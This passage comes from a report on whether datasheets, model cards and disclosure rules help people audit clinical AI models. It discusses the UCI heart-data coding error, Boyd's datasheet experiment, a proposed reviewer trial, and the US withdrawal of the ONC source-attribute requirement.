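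The error had almost no effect on conventional models, which helps explain why it lasted so long. A model learns that patients with code 4 are often ill, however the documentation defines that code. In tests on the Cleveland data, logistic regression made identical predictions with the original and corrected codes, and the scores of other common methods changed by at most 0.002 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

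Language models were affected because they take the words as input. Pattabhi gave three small models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, and asked whether the patient had the disease.

| Model | Documented meanings | Corrected meanings | Chest pain left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.789 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 0.779 | 0.626 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.673 | 0.795 | 0.638 |

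Two of the three models did better with no information about chest pain than with the documented meanings. When the models received all 13 items of information about each patient, the correction helped much less, by 0.002 to 0.077. These were small models with no training on the task, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

A conventional model could still harm patients if a hospital used it with the documented codes. Suppose a patient with typical angina should have an estimated risk of 73%, but staff follow the documentation and enter code 1 instead of code 4. With the coefficient of 1.10 in the table above, this lowers the log-odds of disease by 3.3, which divides the odds by about 27 and reduces the estimated risk to about 9%. No test on the UCI files would reveal this error, because the test patients have the same codes as the training patients.

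### Cheap checks for false answers

The UCI documentation gives every code in this column a meaning, and each meaning is a recognised medical category. It would score full marks for completeness and pass a format check, and a jury of language models would approve any model card that repeated it. Someone can find the error only by comparing the documentation with something else.

| Check | What it shows in the UCI data |
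|---|---|
| Compare the outcome in each category with what a clinician would expect | Disease in 72.9% of patients supposedly without pain, and in 30.4% of those with supposed typical angina |
| Compare the column with a related one | Angina during exercise in 51–71% of patients supposedly without pain, depending on the site |
| Look up some patients in the original records | All three features of typical angina in 335 of 352 patients supposedly without pain |
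| Reproduce a table from the original study | No match for any of 16 figures |
| Count patients as well as rows | 302 patients in the 1,025 rows of one popular copy |
| Compare a copy with its source | A reversed outcome in the same copy |

The first two checks take a few minutes and need only the public files and some medical knowledge. A developer could run both without releasing any patient records and include the results in the datasheet. At Northfield, for example, the developer could report how many patients with and without a pneumonia label received antibiotics. If the proportion was not clearly higher among those with the label, a reviewer should ask why.

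An unexpected result can occur even when the documentation is correct. The pneumonia patients with asthma who appeared to be at low risk did die less often, because they received intensive care. Pattabhi therefore advises researchers to check the data before trying to explain a result that contradicts settled medical knowledge.

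## Whether documentation changes what reviewers notice and do

Even accurate documentation makes no difference unless a reviewer acts on it. Suppose a hospital committee is considering the Northfield model and reads in the datasheet that a program extracted the training labels from old reports. That could affect the committee's audit in four ways:

- Noticing: a member realises that some of the labels may be wrong.
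- Asking: the committee requests the program's error rate from the developer.
- Testing: a radiologist rereads a sample of the X-rays, which nobody had planned to do.
- Deciding: the committee rejects the model, or limits how doctors may use it.

Changes in what reviewers notice and changes in what they do need separate evidence, because one does not guarantee the other. A committee may notice a weak label and buy the model anyway. It may also ask for details because a field is blank, before it has noticed anything wrong. Documentation has no effect if nobody opens it, which has reportedly been a problem with the source attributes that American rules required.

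Most research on documentation does not measure whether it changes decisions. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies and found little evidence that directly links documentation to better governance. They list 26 of the 37 formats as tested only for feasibility, by filling in the form for an example, and four as not evaluated. They do give a good reason to expect some effect, which is that testing a finished model cannot reveal how people built it. For example, an auditor can measure a model's sensitivity without documents but cannot work out from the model what instructions the labellers received.

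### Where documents enter an audit

Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out an internal audit, in which a company's own auditors examine its product. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm. They ask the product team for its requirements document and its statement of principles.
2. Mapping: they identify and interview the people involved, review existing records of the product's development, and start ranking the ways it could fail.
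3. Artifact collection: they check which of the expected documents exist, including datasheets and model cards.
4. Testing: they read the documents, then try to make the product fail in the ways that worry them most.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the original aims, agree on remedies with the engineers, and write a report.

In the paper's example, an invented company goes through these stages to audit a smile detector for photo booths. At the collection stage, a datasheet for the training photographs shows that 77.8% of the people in them are 45 or younger. At the testing stage, the auditors find that the detector works less well for some under-represented groups. At the reflection stage, they could recommend training a new version on more diverse photographs. The example illustrates how an audit could get from a document to a decision, but it is not evidence that real audits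 go this way.

Unlike outsiders, internal auditors can sometimes make the product team write a missing datasheet, or write it themselves. But they work for the organisation they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can turn into reputation management.

#### The medical version

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the five stages for health care. It is meant for hospitals as well as developers, so it must work for auditors who cannot change the model and may never see its training data.

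Liu and colleagues consider access to the complete training data a low priority. A model can make almost no errors on its training data and still fail on new patients, so reviewers learn little from its training errors. But they call a datasheet for the same data extremely valuable, because it can show which groups have few patients in the data, and the model may fail on those groups. Developers can share a datasheet without releasing any records, and Liu and colleagues expect them to share one whenever possible. The hospital also prepares a datasheet for the data it will feed into the model, which it can compare with the developer's.

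Auditors also request a model card, earlier test results, and a data flow diagram, which traces the data from the scanner to the model and records any exclusions. They rank each possible failure by its severity, its likelihood, and the chance that staff would catch it in time, then use the ranking to decide what to test first. The table shows how this could work for the Northfield model, with some further invented details.

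| Document | Relevant entry | Risk | Test that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | Adults in emergency departments | Outpatient clinics would get mostly false alarms | Run the model on past outpatients |
| Datasheet, composition | Two hospitals, with no count of pneumonia cases at each | The model may recognise the hospital instead of the disease | Measure performance at each hospital separately |
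| Datasheet, labelling | A program extracted training labels from reports | The model may have learned the program's mistakes | Have radiologists reread samples of positive and negative X-rays |
| Data flow diagram | Staff removed unreadable X-rays before the test | Performance will be lower on everyday images | Run the model on every X-ray from one month |
| Model card | Sensitivity of 70% at Eastbrook | The model may miss cases at other community hospitals | Test it on more patients from such hospitals |

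A documented fault can point an auditor to a test that is otherwise easy to miss. For example, an auditor who knows about the chest drains in the NIH X-rays can test a pneumothorax model separately on patients with and without them. Liu and colleagues reproduce the results of one such test, in which the model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without (0.5 is chance).

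#### A fault that no document listed

Oakden-Rayner also carried out the example audit that Liu and colleagues describe, which examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The audit materials included design documents, earlier test results, the test images and the model itself. The most important finding came from going through the model's mistakes one by one. Many of the patients in these cases had abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease, which deforms bone.

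Nobody had labelled these patients as a group, so no datasheet could have reported how many there were or how the model performed on them. The discovery led to extra labelling of all the hips with abnormal bones and joints. The model was wrong in 50% of those cases, compared with 2.5% overall. The audit recommended further monitoring and, if the problem proved real, excluding such patients from the intended use.

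The finding therefore affected both testing and the proposed decision, but it came from examining errors, and a reviewer who had only the documents would have missed the fault. The documents did help the auditor plan the work and define what counted as a serious failure.

### Boyd's experiment with datasheets

The best experiment on whether a datasheet helps people notice problems is in Boyd's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students. The participants averaged 3.5 years of experience. Boyd randomly assigned 11 of them to do a task with a datasheet and the other 12 to do the same task without one.

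In the task, a fictional chain of jewellery shops wanted a program to find faces in security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 face photographs and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them. They worked on their own computers and thought aloud while Boyd recorded their voices and screens.

Boyd had deliberately chosen a problematic set of photographs. About 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people, so a program trained on them might work badly for women and people who are not white. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication.

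Afterwards, Boyd interviewed the participants, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, during the task | 7 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 of 11 | 3 of 12 |
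| In answer to the direct question | 2 of 11 | 5 of 12 |
| Never | 1 of 11 | 0 of 12 |

Four of the seven participants in the datasheet group raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, which suggests that it prompted them. Two of them did so on reaching an answer about confidentiality. Another noticed the phrase "basic demographic representativeness" and wondered about skin tones. The only participant who never raised an issue had a datasheet but did not read it.

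The difference between the groups, 64% compared with 33%, could still be due to chance. Boyd's chapter gives no significance test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.22. This means that a split at least this unlikely would occur about 22% of the time if the datasheet had no effect. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated by Newcombe's method, runs from 9 percentage points in favour of having no datasheet to 59 points in favour of having one, so the results are compatible with both a large benefit and none.

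The results are less encouraging for biased training data, the issue most like a fault in a clinical dataset. In Boyd's breakdown by issue, five of the 11 people with a datasheet mentioned biased training data during the task, as did four of the 12 without one. Much of the overall difference therefore came from other issues, such as privacy.

Once Boyd had asked directly in the interview, everyone without a datasheet had named at least one issue. Auditors are more like people who have just been asked, because their job is to look for problems. A datasheet may therefore do little to help them notice that something is wrong, but more to help them identify the particular fault.

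#### What participants did with the information

One participant took the existence of the datasheet as reassurance, remarking that perhaps "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". Such reassurance could make a reviewer less careful, but this participant then read the datasheet closely and spent more than nine minutes thinking through the ethical issues, longer than anyone else. The datasheet gave them a reason to ask how the creators had checked that every photograph contained a face. If a program had done it, the dataset might include only faces that programs already find easy to recognise.

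Another participant dismissed most of the datasheet as irrelevant, but changed their mind when they read that no one had analysed the impact on the people photographed. The participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

Looking at the data does not replace having counts of who is in it. One person without a datasheet knew about research on bias in face recognition and raised the subject almost immediately. They then looked at the photographs and judged them "almost uniformly distributed", although nearly nine in ten of the people in them appeared to be white.

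Datasheets may also have affected decisions. All four participants who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided split only about 4% of the time, but participants proposed so many different remedies that at least one could easily divide the groups this way by luck. A participant without a datasheet considered the more drastic step of stopping the project.

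#### How far the results carry over

The experiment was outside health care, and the participants were engineers planning a project, not auditors judging someone else's. Boyd counted ethical issues, such as privacy and discrimination, and did not test structural faults such as leakage or wrong labels. A reader can object to face recognition in shops without analysing the dataset, but to find leakage they would have to add up the patients in each part of the split.

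Boyd also wrote the datasheet to acknowledge two of the problems, so the experiment tested whether people notice a disclosed problem, not whether they can infer an undisclosed one or detect a false answer. Boyd knew which participants had a datasheet when classifying their remarks, and participants may have noticed issues without mentioning them.

Ten of the 11 people who received a datasheet read at least part of it without being told to, which is encouraging for anyone who writes them. Three exclaimed at its length and closed it, but returned when they had questions about the data. A hospital committee with several products to consider might not go back to a datasheet it had closed.

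### Can readers understand a model card?

A reviewer who misunderstands a document is unlikely to find anything by using it. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) compared a standard model card with their own interactive version. Both cards described a program that classifies the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative.

The team first held one-hour interviews with ten experts in machine learning, language technology and ethics, who commented on mock-ups. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand the standard card or know what to do with it. One expert thought the model did well for a particular subgroup, but withdrew that judgement after noticing how few examples there were. The team therefore added a warning for small subgroups to the interactive card.

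The working version let readers type their own sentences, dispute the model's answers, upload data and see results for subgroups they defined. Twenty analysts from business and government then tried both cards. None had a degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science, but all used such models at work.

Eight of the 20 participants could not correctly explain what the model did after reading the standard card. Four thought the model was a general text classifier, and one mistook the training dataset for it. Three others gave the right answer but were unsure of it. After using the interactive card, 18 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

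These ratings are weak evidence for the value of interactivity itself. All participants saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when they saw the interactive one, and there was no control group. The interactive card also had plainer language and a better layout, which participants also valued. Their failure to understand the standard card is more convincing, because they saw that card first and the finding did not depend on a comparison. But the standard card awkwardly combined information about two related models, and participants might have understood a simpler card better.

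For clinical reviewers, the most promising feature is that the reader can test the model on the spot. A hospital could enter X-rays from its own patients and check whether the documented sensitivity holds for them. Liu and colleagues want developers to provide similar access through a website or other connection. Reviewers could then test their questions much sooner, although a few hand-picked examples would not replace a proper sample.

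The interactive card helped less with ethical and safety questions. Only four analysts thought its examples on sensitive subjects could prompt discussion. One asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Two worried that more guidance about ethics and safety would give readers a false sense of security.

### Experiments in health care

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether giving clinicians, hospital committees or regulators a model card or "nutrition label" changes an audit. The closest experiment in health care involved patients.

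In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 American patients to compare made-up labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose the device they would trust more and the one they would rather use. The labels varied in eight ways, so the researchers could estimate how much each piece of information affected these choices.

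| Change to the label | Increase in probability of trust, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding regulatory approval | 19.3 | 16.0 to 22.7 |
| High instead of low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.4 to 18.9 |
| Adding oversight by a health professional | 15.5 | 12.6 to 18.4 |
| Adding the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 12.2 to 16.0 |
| Consent required before data sharing, instead of a right to opt out | 9.0 | 6.9 to 11.1 |
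| Adding an expert endorsement | 7.3 | 4.9 to 9.7 |
| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 0.9 to 4.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety audits | 0.1 | −2.3 to 2.4 |

Labels can change choices, but patients responded most to an authority's approval and barely at all to whether the developer had tested the device on outside data. A reviewer should care a great deal about outside testing, because it shows whether the performance figures are likely to hold elsewhere. The patients' priorities were reasonable for people who cannot check the data, but a committee that read a label the same way would learn very little about the dataset.

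Expert reviewers may read labels differently from patients. Good accuracy figures increased trust by 22 points among patients with high health literacy and by 11 points among those with low health literacy. However, more trust is a good result only if the device deserves it, and the experiment measured trust and preference without including a hidden fault for anyone to find.

*Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* interviewed patients about a similar label and also found that information about accuracy and approval often increased trust. A screen about limitations had a different effect, and some patients liked it because it prompted them to take questions to their clinicians. This is a small example of documentation leading people to seek more information.

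Research on clinicians has mostly examined how they respond to an AI system's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, of which 28 reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, but only 11 documented a favourable change in clinicians' behaviour. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, accept or reject AI recommendations in invented cases. Neither paper tested documentation, but they show that researchers can recruit health professionals for such experiments and record their actions as well as their stated views.

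There also seem to be few published audits in which reviewers attribute a finding to a datasheet or model card. The closest case is the review of Epic's model briefs, after which the company added confidence intervals. That review improved the documents, but this doesn't show that any hospital made a different decision.

### False assurance

Critics of documentation fear it could make audits worse. A reviewer who receives a long, professional-looking datasheet may assume that the developer was careful and that somebody has already looked for problems, and so check less than they would have without one. If the documentation is wrong, as it was for decades in the UCI heart disease files, the hospital is worse off than if it had known it had no information about the data.

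Each step in this argument is plausible. Boyd's participant was reassured by the mere existence of a datasheet, and patients trusted devices more when a label mentioned approval. Developers also choose what to emphasise. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) analysed 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, three documentation formats, three earlier studies and ten model cards. It found that developers wrote mainly about capabilities and reliability and tended to overlook fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. A reader who takes such a card as a full account would get too favourable a picture.

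Nobody has shown that reviewers who have a document check less. The participant in Boyd's study who felt reassured went on to question the data more thoroughly than any other participant. Winecoff and Bogen cite evidence that practitioners often glance through the documentation and then arrange a meeting to ask for details. If so, documents may prompt further questions more often than they stop reviewers from asking them. Hospitals usually have less chance to arrange such a meeting, because the people who know the answers work for another company.

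Defenders reply that people can hold a developer to a written answer. Suppose the Northfield model card gives a sensitivity of 90% for emergency patients. A hospital runs the model on 40 of its own emergency patients with confirmed pneumonia, and the model misses 10. If the true sensitivity there were 90%, the model would miss 10 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The hospital can take this result to the developer and demand an explanation, a correction or its money back. If the card had promised only "high sensitivity", the hospital would have no specific figure to dispute.

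The developer could answer that the hospital's patients were harder to diagnose. Whether that defence is fair depends on how precisely the card described the test patients. Details about composition therefore help a reviewer predict problems and make it harder for the developer to explain a failure away. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance that model providers claim and the performance others get in independent use. This is a reason for reviewers to be wary of documented figures, but the figures are still useful, since nobody could have measured the gap without them.

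The defence works only if the claim is specific enough to be false, someone can check it, and the developer loses something if the claim proves false. A large teaching hospital with a data science team and a good contract may meet all three conditions. A small hospital that buys its software as part of a larger package may meet none, and its risk of false assurance is probably greater. It would do better to treat an answer it cannot check as a promise and ask for it to be written into the contract.

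### A trial that could settle the matter

Researchers could test both arguments in one trial by planting faults in the files they give to reviewers, such as auditors, hospital committee members and regulators. The DocML study did something similar, but with people who write model cards rather than people who read them.

Each reviewer would judge eight invented clinical models. Six would have a serious fault of a kind that has occurred in real datasets:

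- images of the same patients in the training and test sets
- nearly all the ill patients from one hospital
- adults with the disease compared with healthy children
- a label that records spending on care in a model meant to measure need
- a category code with its meaning reversed
- a claim of equal performance that rests on a handful of cases

The other two models would have no serious fault. Without them, a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything, just as a test that flags every patient has a sensitivity of 100%.

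The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to four groups.

| Group | What reviewers receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A product description and overall performance results | A baseline |
| Accurate | The basic file, with a datasheet and model card that contain enough information to find the fault | To measure the benefit of good documentation |
| Misleading | The basic file, with equally polished documents that omit the fault or give a false answer about it | To measure false assurance |
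| Questions | The basic file, with a list of questions to consider but no answers | To separate the effect of prompting from that of information |

The questions group is necessary because in Boyd's interviews, nearly everyone who had not yet mentioned an issue raised one when asked directly. If a one-page list of questions works as well as a completed datasheet, hospitals could start using the list without waiting for developers.

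Every reviewer could ask for more information and choose from a list of tests, such as comparing patient codes, rereading labels or calculating results by site. Each request or test would take up some of a fixed amount of time, so reviewers would have to choose among them, as they do in practice. The researchers would prepare the answers in advance. This design would give even reviewers with misleading documents a fair chance to find the fault.

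The trial could then measure all four effects. Reviewers would list the problems they noticed, and the system would record their requests and tests. Reviewers would finally approve the model, approve it with conditions, or reject it. Assessors who did not know each reviewer's group would decide whether the reviewer had identified the planted fault, and would not count a vague remark about possible bias.

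If misleading documentation gives reviewers false assurance, the misleading group should have a lower detection rate than the basic group, and would probably make fewer requests and run fewer tests. If the misleading group ran as many tests as the others and caught the false answers, that would greatly strengthen the case for treating documents as enforceable claims. Good documentation could also help reviewers notice faults without changing what they approve, which would suggest that hospitals need firmer decision rules more than longer forms.

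The trial would have to be much larger than Boyd's. Suppose accurate documents raise the detection rate from 50% to 65%. Researchers would need about 170 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. But judgements by one person are correlated, since a careful reviewer will tend to do well on every file. If the correlation is 0.2 and each reviewer judges six files, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, which doubles the requirement to 340 judgements per group. That takes 57 reviewers per group, or 228 across the four groups.

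Assigning files with datasheets to one group of reviewers and files without them to another keeps the two conditions from affecting each other. Having each reviewer judge both kinds of file might cost less, but someone who has read a good datasheet knows what to ask about the next model, even if that model has no datasheet.

Reviewers in an experiment may also be more alert than a busy committee, and they face no pressure from a colleague who wants the product or a supplier waiting for a signature. A later experiment could randomise whole committees, which would need more people but would show whether a fault that one member notices still affects the decision after the committee has discussed it.

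## Rules that require disclosure, and the American requirement that was withdrawn

From January 2025, the United States required companies that sold certified health-record software to give hospitals a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supplied with it. The government had no control group and no plan for measuring the results. In October 2026 it decided to drop the requirement, partly because it had seen no sign that anyone was reading those facts.

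### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs the certification programme for health-record software. The programme is voluntary for companies, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals in the US use certified software, according to the California Department of Justice (2026).

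ONC introduced the disclosure requirement in its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024. The requirement covered software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions. In a guide for developers, ONC (2024) gave examples such as models that predict sepsis or readmission, find tumours in images, or draft clinical notes. A body mass index calculator was outside the rule because its formula doesn't come from training data.

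HTI-1 required developers to make 31 items of information, called source attributes, available for each tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces the legal text. Twelve attributes cover the tool's maker and funding, output, intended use, known risks and updates. The other 19 cover data, validation and fairness.

| Subject | What the developer had to describe | Attributes | Could the entry be "not available"? |
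|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Who was included and excluded, which personal characteristics the model uses, how representative the data are, and how relevant they are to the intended setting | 4 | No |
| Fairness in development | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias | 2 | No |
| External validation | Where the outside data came from, who ran the test, how representative the data were, and how the test worked | 4 | Yes |
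| Performance on data from the training source | Validity and fairness | 2 | No |
| Performance on outside data | Validity and fairness | 2 | Yes |
| Effect on patients | References to studies of outcomes such as deaths or length of stay | 1 | Yes |
| Monitoring | How, and how often, the developer checks validity and fairness | 2 | No |
| Performance on local data | Validity and fairness | 2 | Yes |

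This is a reasonable outline of a model card, but none of the 31 attributes covers how the labels were made. A company supplying the Northfield model could have completed every field without revealing that a program extracted the training labels from old reports. There was also no field for the number of patients, missing values or how the developer split the data, so a reviewer could not have used the attributes to check for leakage.

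ONC did not specify any measures of validity or fairness, or set any minimum results. The Northfield model could have satisfied the validity attribute with a sensitivity of 90% at the two original hospitals, and the fairness attribute with similar results for men and women. The gap between 95% at Northfield and 70% at Eastbrook might not have appeared, because ONC listed personal characteristics such as race, sex and date of birth, but not the hospital.

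The attributes would have been more useful for catching a badly chosen label. HTI-1 required a developer to describe both the output and the intended use, so a committee could have noticed that the algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted health care costs but was used to identify health needs.

### Who filled in the fields, and who could read them

Record companies had to supply the content only for tools they provided as part of their certified software, including tools made by others that they had built into their own products. For tools that a hospital developed or bought separately, the record company only had to provide fields that the hospital's staff could fill in. In a separate explainer, ONC (2024) clarified that record companies were not responsible for the accuracy of what their users entered.

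If Eastbrook's record company included the Northfield model in its certified software, the company had to complete the attributes. If Eastbrook bought the model directly from the developer, nobody had to complete them, even if the alarms appeared on the same screen. Much of the imaging AI that hospitals buy from specialist companies was therefore outside the requirement.

The software had to show the attributes to "a limited set of identified users". Each hospital chose these users, who could be administrators, a few senior clinicians or a larger group. Patients, journal referees and outside researchers had no right to see the entries. The company had to publish only a summary of how it managed the risks of its tools.

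For 11 attributes, the software had to indicate when the information was not available. These were the nine marked "yes" in the table and two on the schedule for updates and corrections, although the table in ONC's guide flags only the first nine. The remaining attributes had to be complete and up to date, but the guide allowed some flexibility. For example, if a company built a tool from a published formula, such as the LACE+ score for readmission, and had no access to the original training data, it could state that a description was unavailable and impossible to recreate.

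From "not available" under external validation, a committee could learn that the company had no outside test results to show. Either nobody had tested the model elsewhere or the company could not obtain the results, and the hospital would have to ask which.

Companies attested to a certification body that their software met the requirement. According to the guide, no one had to test the entries, and there was no test tool or procedure for doing so. A hospital that read the entries was therefore relying mostly on the company's word, although the certification body could ask for supporting documents. From January 2025, companies also had to keep the attributes up to date.

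HTI-1 required no information about labels, covered only part of the market, and involved little checking. So even if it failed to change what hospitals did, a better requirement might have done more.

### How ONC withdrew the requirement

ONC proposed the withdrawal on 29 December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one containing the source attributes. The comment period ended in February 2026.

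ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. The rule removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, which Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) describes as a significant retreat from the original plan. ONC gave up 20 of its proposed removals but went ahead with removing the source attributes. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the old requirement applies until then.

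Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends the requirements to manage the risks of predictive tools and to review the attributes regularly. It removes the whole provision on access and modification, so certified software no longer has to include the fields where hospitals could document tools from other sources. Companies can keep all of these features if their customers want them.

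ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), contains the fullest official explanation. ONC argued that clinicians lacked the time or technical knowledge to use the attributes, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that the requirement covered health record companies but not their competitors, and that it held back innovation. It also cited a January 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before that policy existed, but said the two had similar aims.

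Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the final rule, reports similar reasons: clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

### What ONC knew about use

The claim about clinicians came from a letter that the EHR Association, which represents electronic health record companies, sent to ONC on 16 April 2025, when the requirement had been in force for 15 weeks. The association's members bore the cost of the requirement and had asked ONC to remove it, though they may well know how clinicians use their software. After the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

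ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" a source attribute. This is weak evidence that nobody used them, because ONC gave no count of how often people had opened them. It does not appear to have surveyed hospitals, and HTI-1 had not required companies to record or report how many people looked. Independent researchers could not easily measure use either, because outsiders could not see the entries.

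Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC cited reports from three large health record companies to show that clinicians routinely used a feature for updating medication lists. Epic's customers alone had used it to reconcile 66 million medications. Those reports covered 2024, before the source attributes were in use, so they could not have included figures on them. ONC could have waited a year and asked for equivalent figures on the attributes, which would have taken little effort compared with writing a rule.

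ONC concluded from the lack of evidence that it had been "incorrect" to assume the attributes would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians. That conclusion is too firm, because the proposal appeared less than 12 months after the requirement took effect. A hospital might review a predictive tool only when first switching it on, and a study of those decisions would need time to collect cases and get published.

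#### Bedside use and use in an audit

Even an accurate count of the clinicians who open a tool's attributes would not have shown whether the people auditing the tool read them. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and ten predictive tools. Before the hospital switches on each tool, a committee of five people, none of them among the 2,000, reads all its attributes. If no clinician ever opens them, the count is zero even though the committee has read the attributes of all ten tools.

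| Measure of use | Result |
|---|---|
| People who read any attributes | 5 of 2,005 (0.2%) |
| Tools whose attributes someone read before approval | 10 of 10 (100%) |

At this hospital the attributes are part of every audit, yet a survey of users would show that almost nobody reads them. A survey could also show high use where the attributes change no decisions, if every clinician clicked on them out of curiosity but the committee ignored them.

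A better study would start with a sample of decisions to adopt, limit or reject a tool. For each one, researchers would find out whether anyone had read the attributes, what they then asked the company, and whether the answer affected the decision. Neither ONC nor its critics produced such a study.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the proposal opposed the removal, and that some identified the real readers as hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. Commenters are not a random sample, so the majority is weak evidence by itself. But ONC had once held a similar view of who would use the attributes. Its 2024 guide expected them to help users, including health systems, navigate the market for AI, which is a task for purchasers rather than bedside clinicians.

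### California's objection

The most detailed objection available comes from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who wrote to ONC on the last day of the comment period. In August 2022 his office had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they bought. The California Department of Justice reports that many hospitals relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how sellers had built their models, because the sellers treated the important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that affected bias.

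These answers are good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but weaker evidence that the source attributes supplied it, because the inquiry began more than two years before the attributes were available. According to the letter, providers have told the office they need understandable and comprehensive information, but it gives no example of a hospital that rejected a tool, tested it or changed its use because of an attribute.

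The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by CHAI, the coalition behind the Applied Model Card. About 90% of more than 150 responses from its members rated transparency in AI as important. That result is expected from members of a group that promotes model cards, and it doesn't show that they read any particular document.

Bonta accepted that some providers might struggle to use the attributes, but argued that ONC should improve them instead of abolishing them. This is a strong point, because HTI-1 left out so much. Adding fields for the source of the labels and the number of patients would have meant little extra work for companies, which already need both facts to build a model. Even taken at face value, ONC's evidence shows a problem with who read the attributes and when, and ONC could have tried giving purchasing teams a copy before they signed a contract.

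#### The expected savings

When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that better information could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, because hospitals would choose more accurate models. By late 2025 it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved hospitals' choices.

The forecast was probably too optimistic from the start. It depended on hospitals reading the attributes, recognising a weaker model, and having a better one available. Many hospitals get their sepsis model from the company that supplies their record system. Replacing the model may mean buying a separate product and connecting it to that system, so a committee could understand the attributes and still keep the model it had.

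The savings from removing the requirement are also uncertain. ONC puts the value of HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, equivalent to about $108 million a year in perpetuity at a 7% discount rate. That total covers all 21 removed or revised criteria, many of them unrelated to AI, so it does not show what the attributes cost or how that cost compares with their benefit.

#### Unequal treatment

Electronic health record companies had a fair complaint about competition. A company had to document its sepsis model, but a start-up selling a rival model directly to the same hospital did not. A hospital comparing the two would have had the required attributes for only one. ONC replied that it lacked the legal authority to cover every developer.

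Bonta called the removal a "lowest common denominator" approach and argued that standards for certified software influence the whole industry. That may be true, since CHAI matched much of its voluntary card to the source attributes. But sellers can choose not to provide a voluntary card. Removing the requirement treats companies more equally, but only because hospitals are no longer guaranteed documentation for certified software, just as they weren't for uncertified software.

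### What is left in the United States

ONC's final argument depends on other safeguards. Three remain, and each gives a reviewer something different.

#### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health care providers that receive federal funds. A federal rule under that section requires these providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In November 2026 Nonalgorithmic described this rule as the only federal safeguard left for many tools inside record systems.

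The duty falls on the hospital, which may not know a model's inputs. HTI-1 made electronic health record companies disclose the use of several of these characteristics, including race, sex and date of birth. Bonta therefore argued that removing these disclosure requirements would make it harder for hospitals to obey a federal rule that ONC was relying on as a substitute. This seems right, because although a hospital can still write to every supplier, it will have to ask about each tool separately, and the rule doesn't require suppliers to answer.

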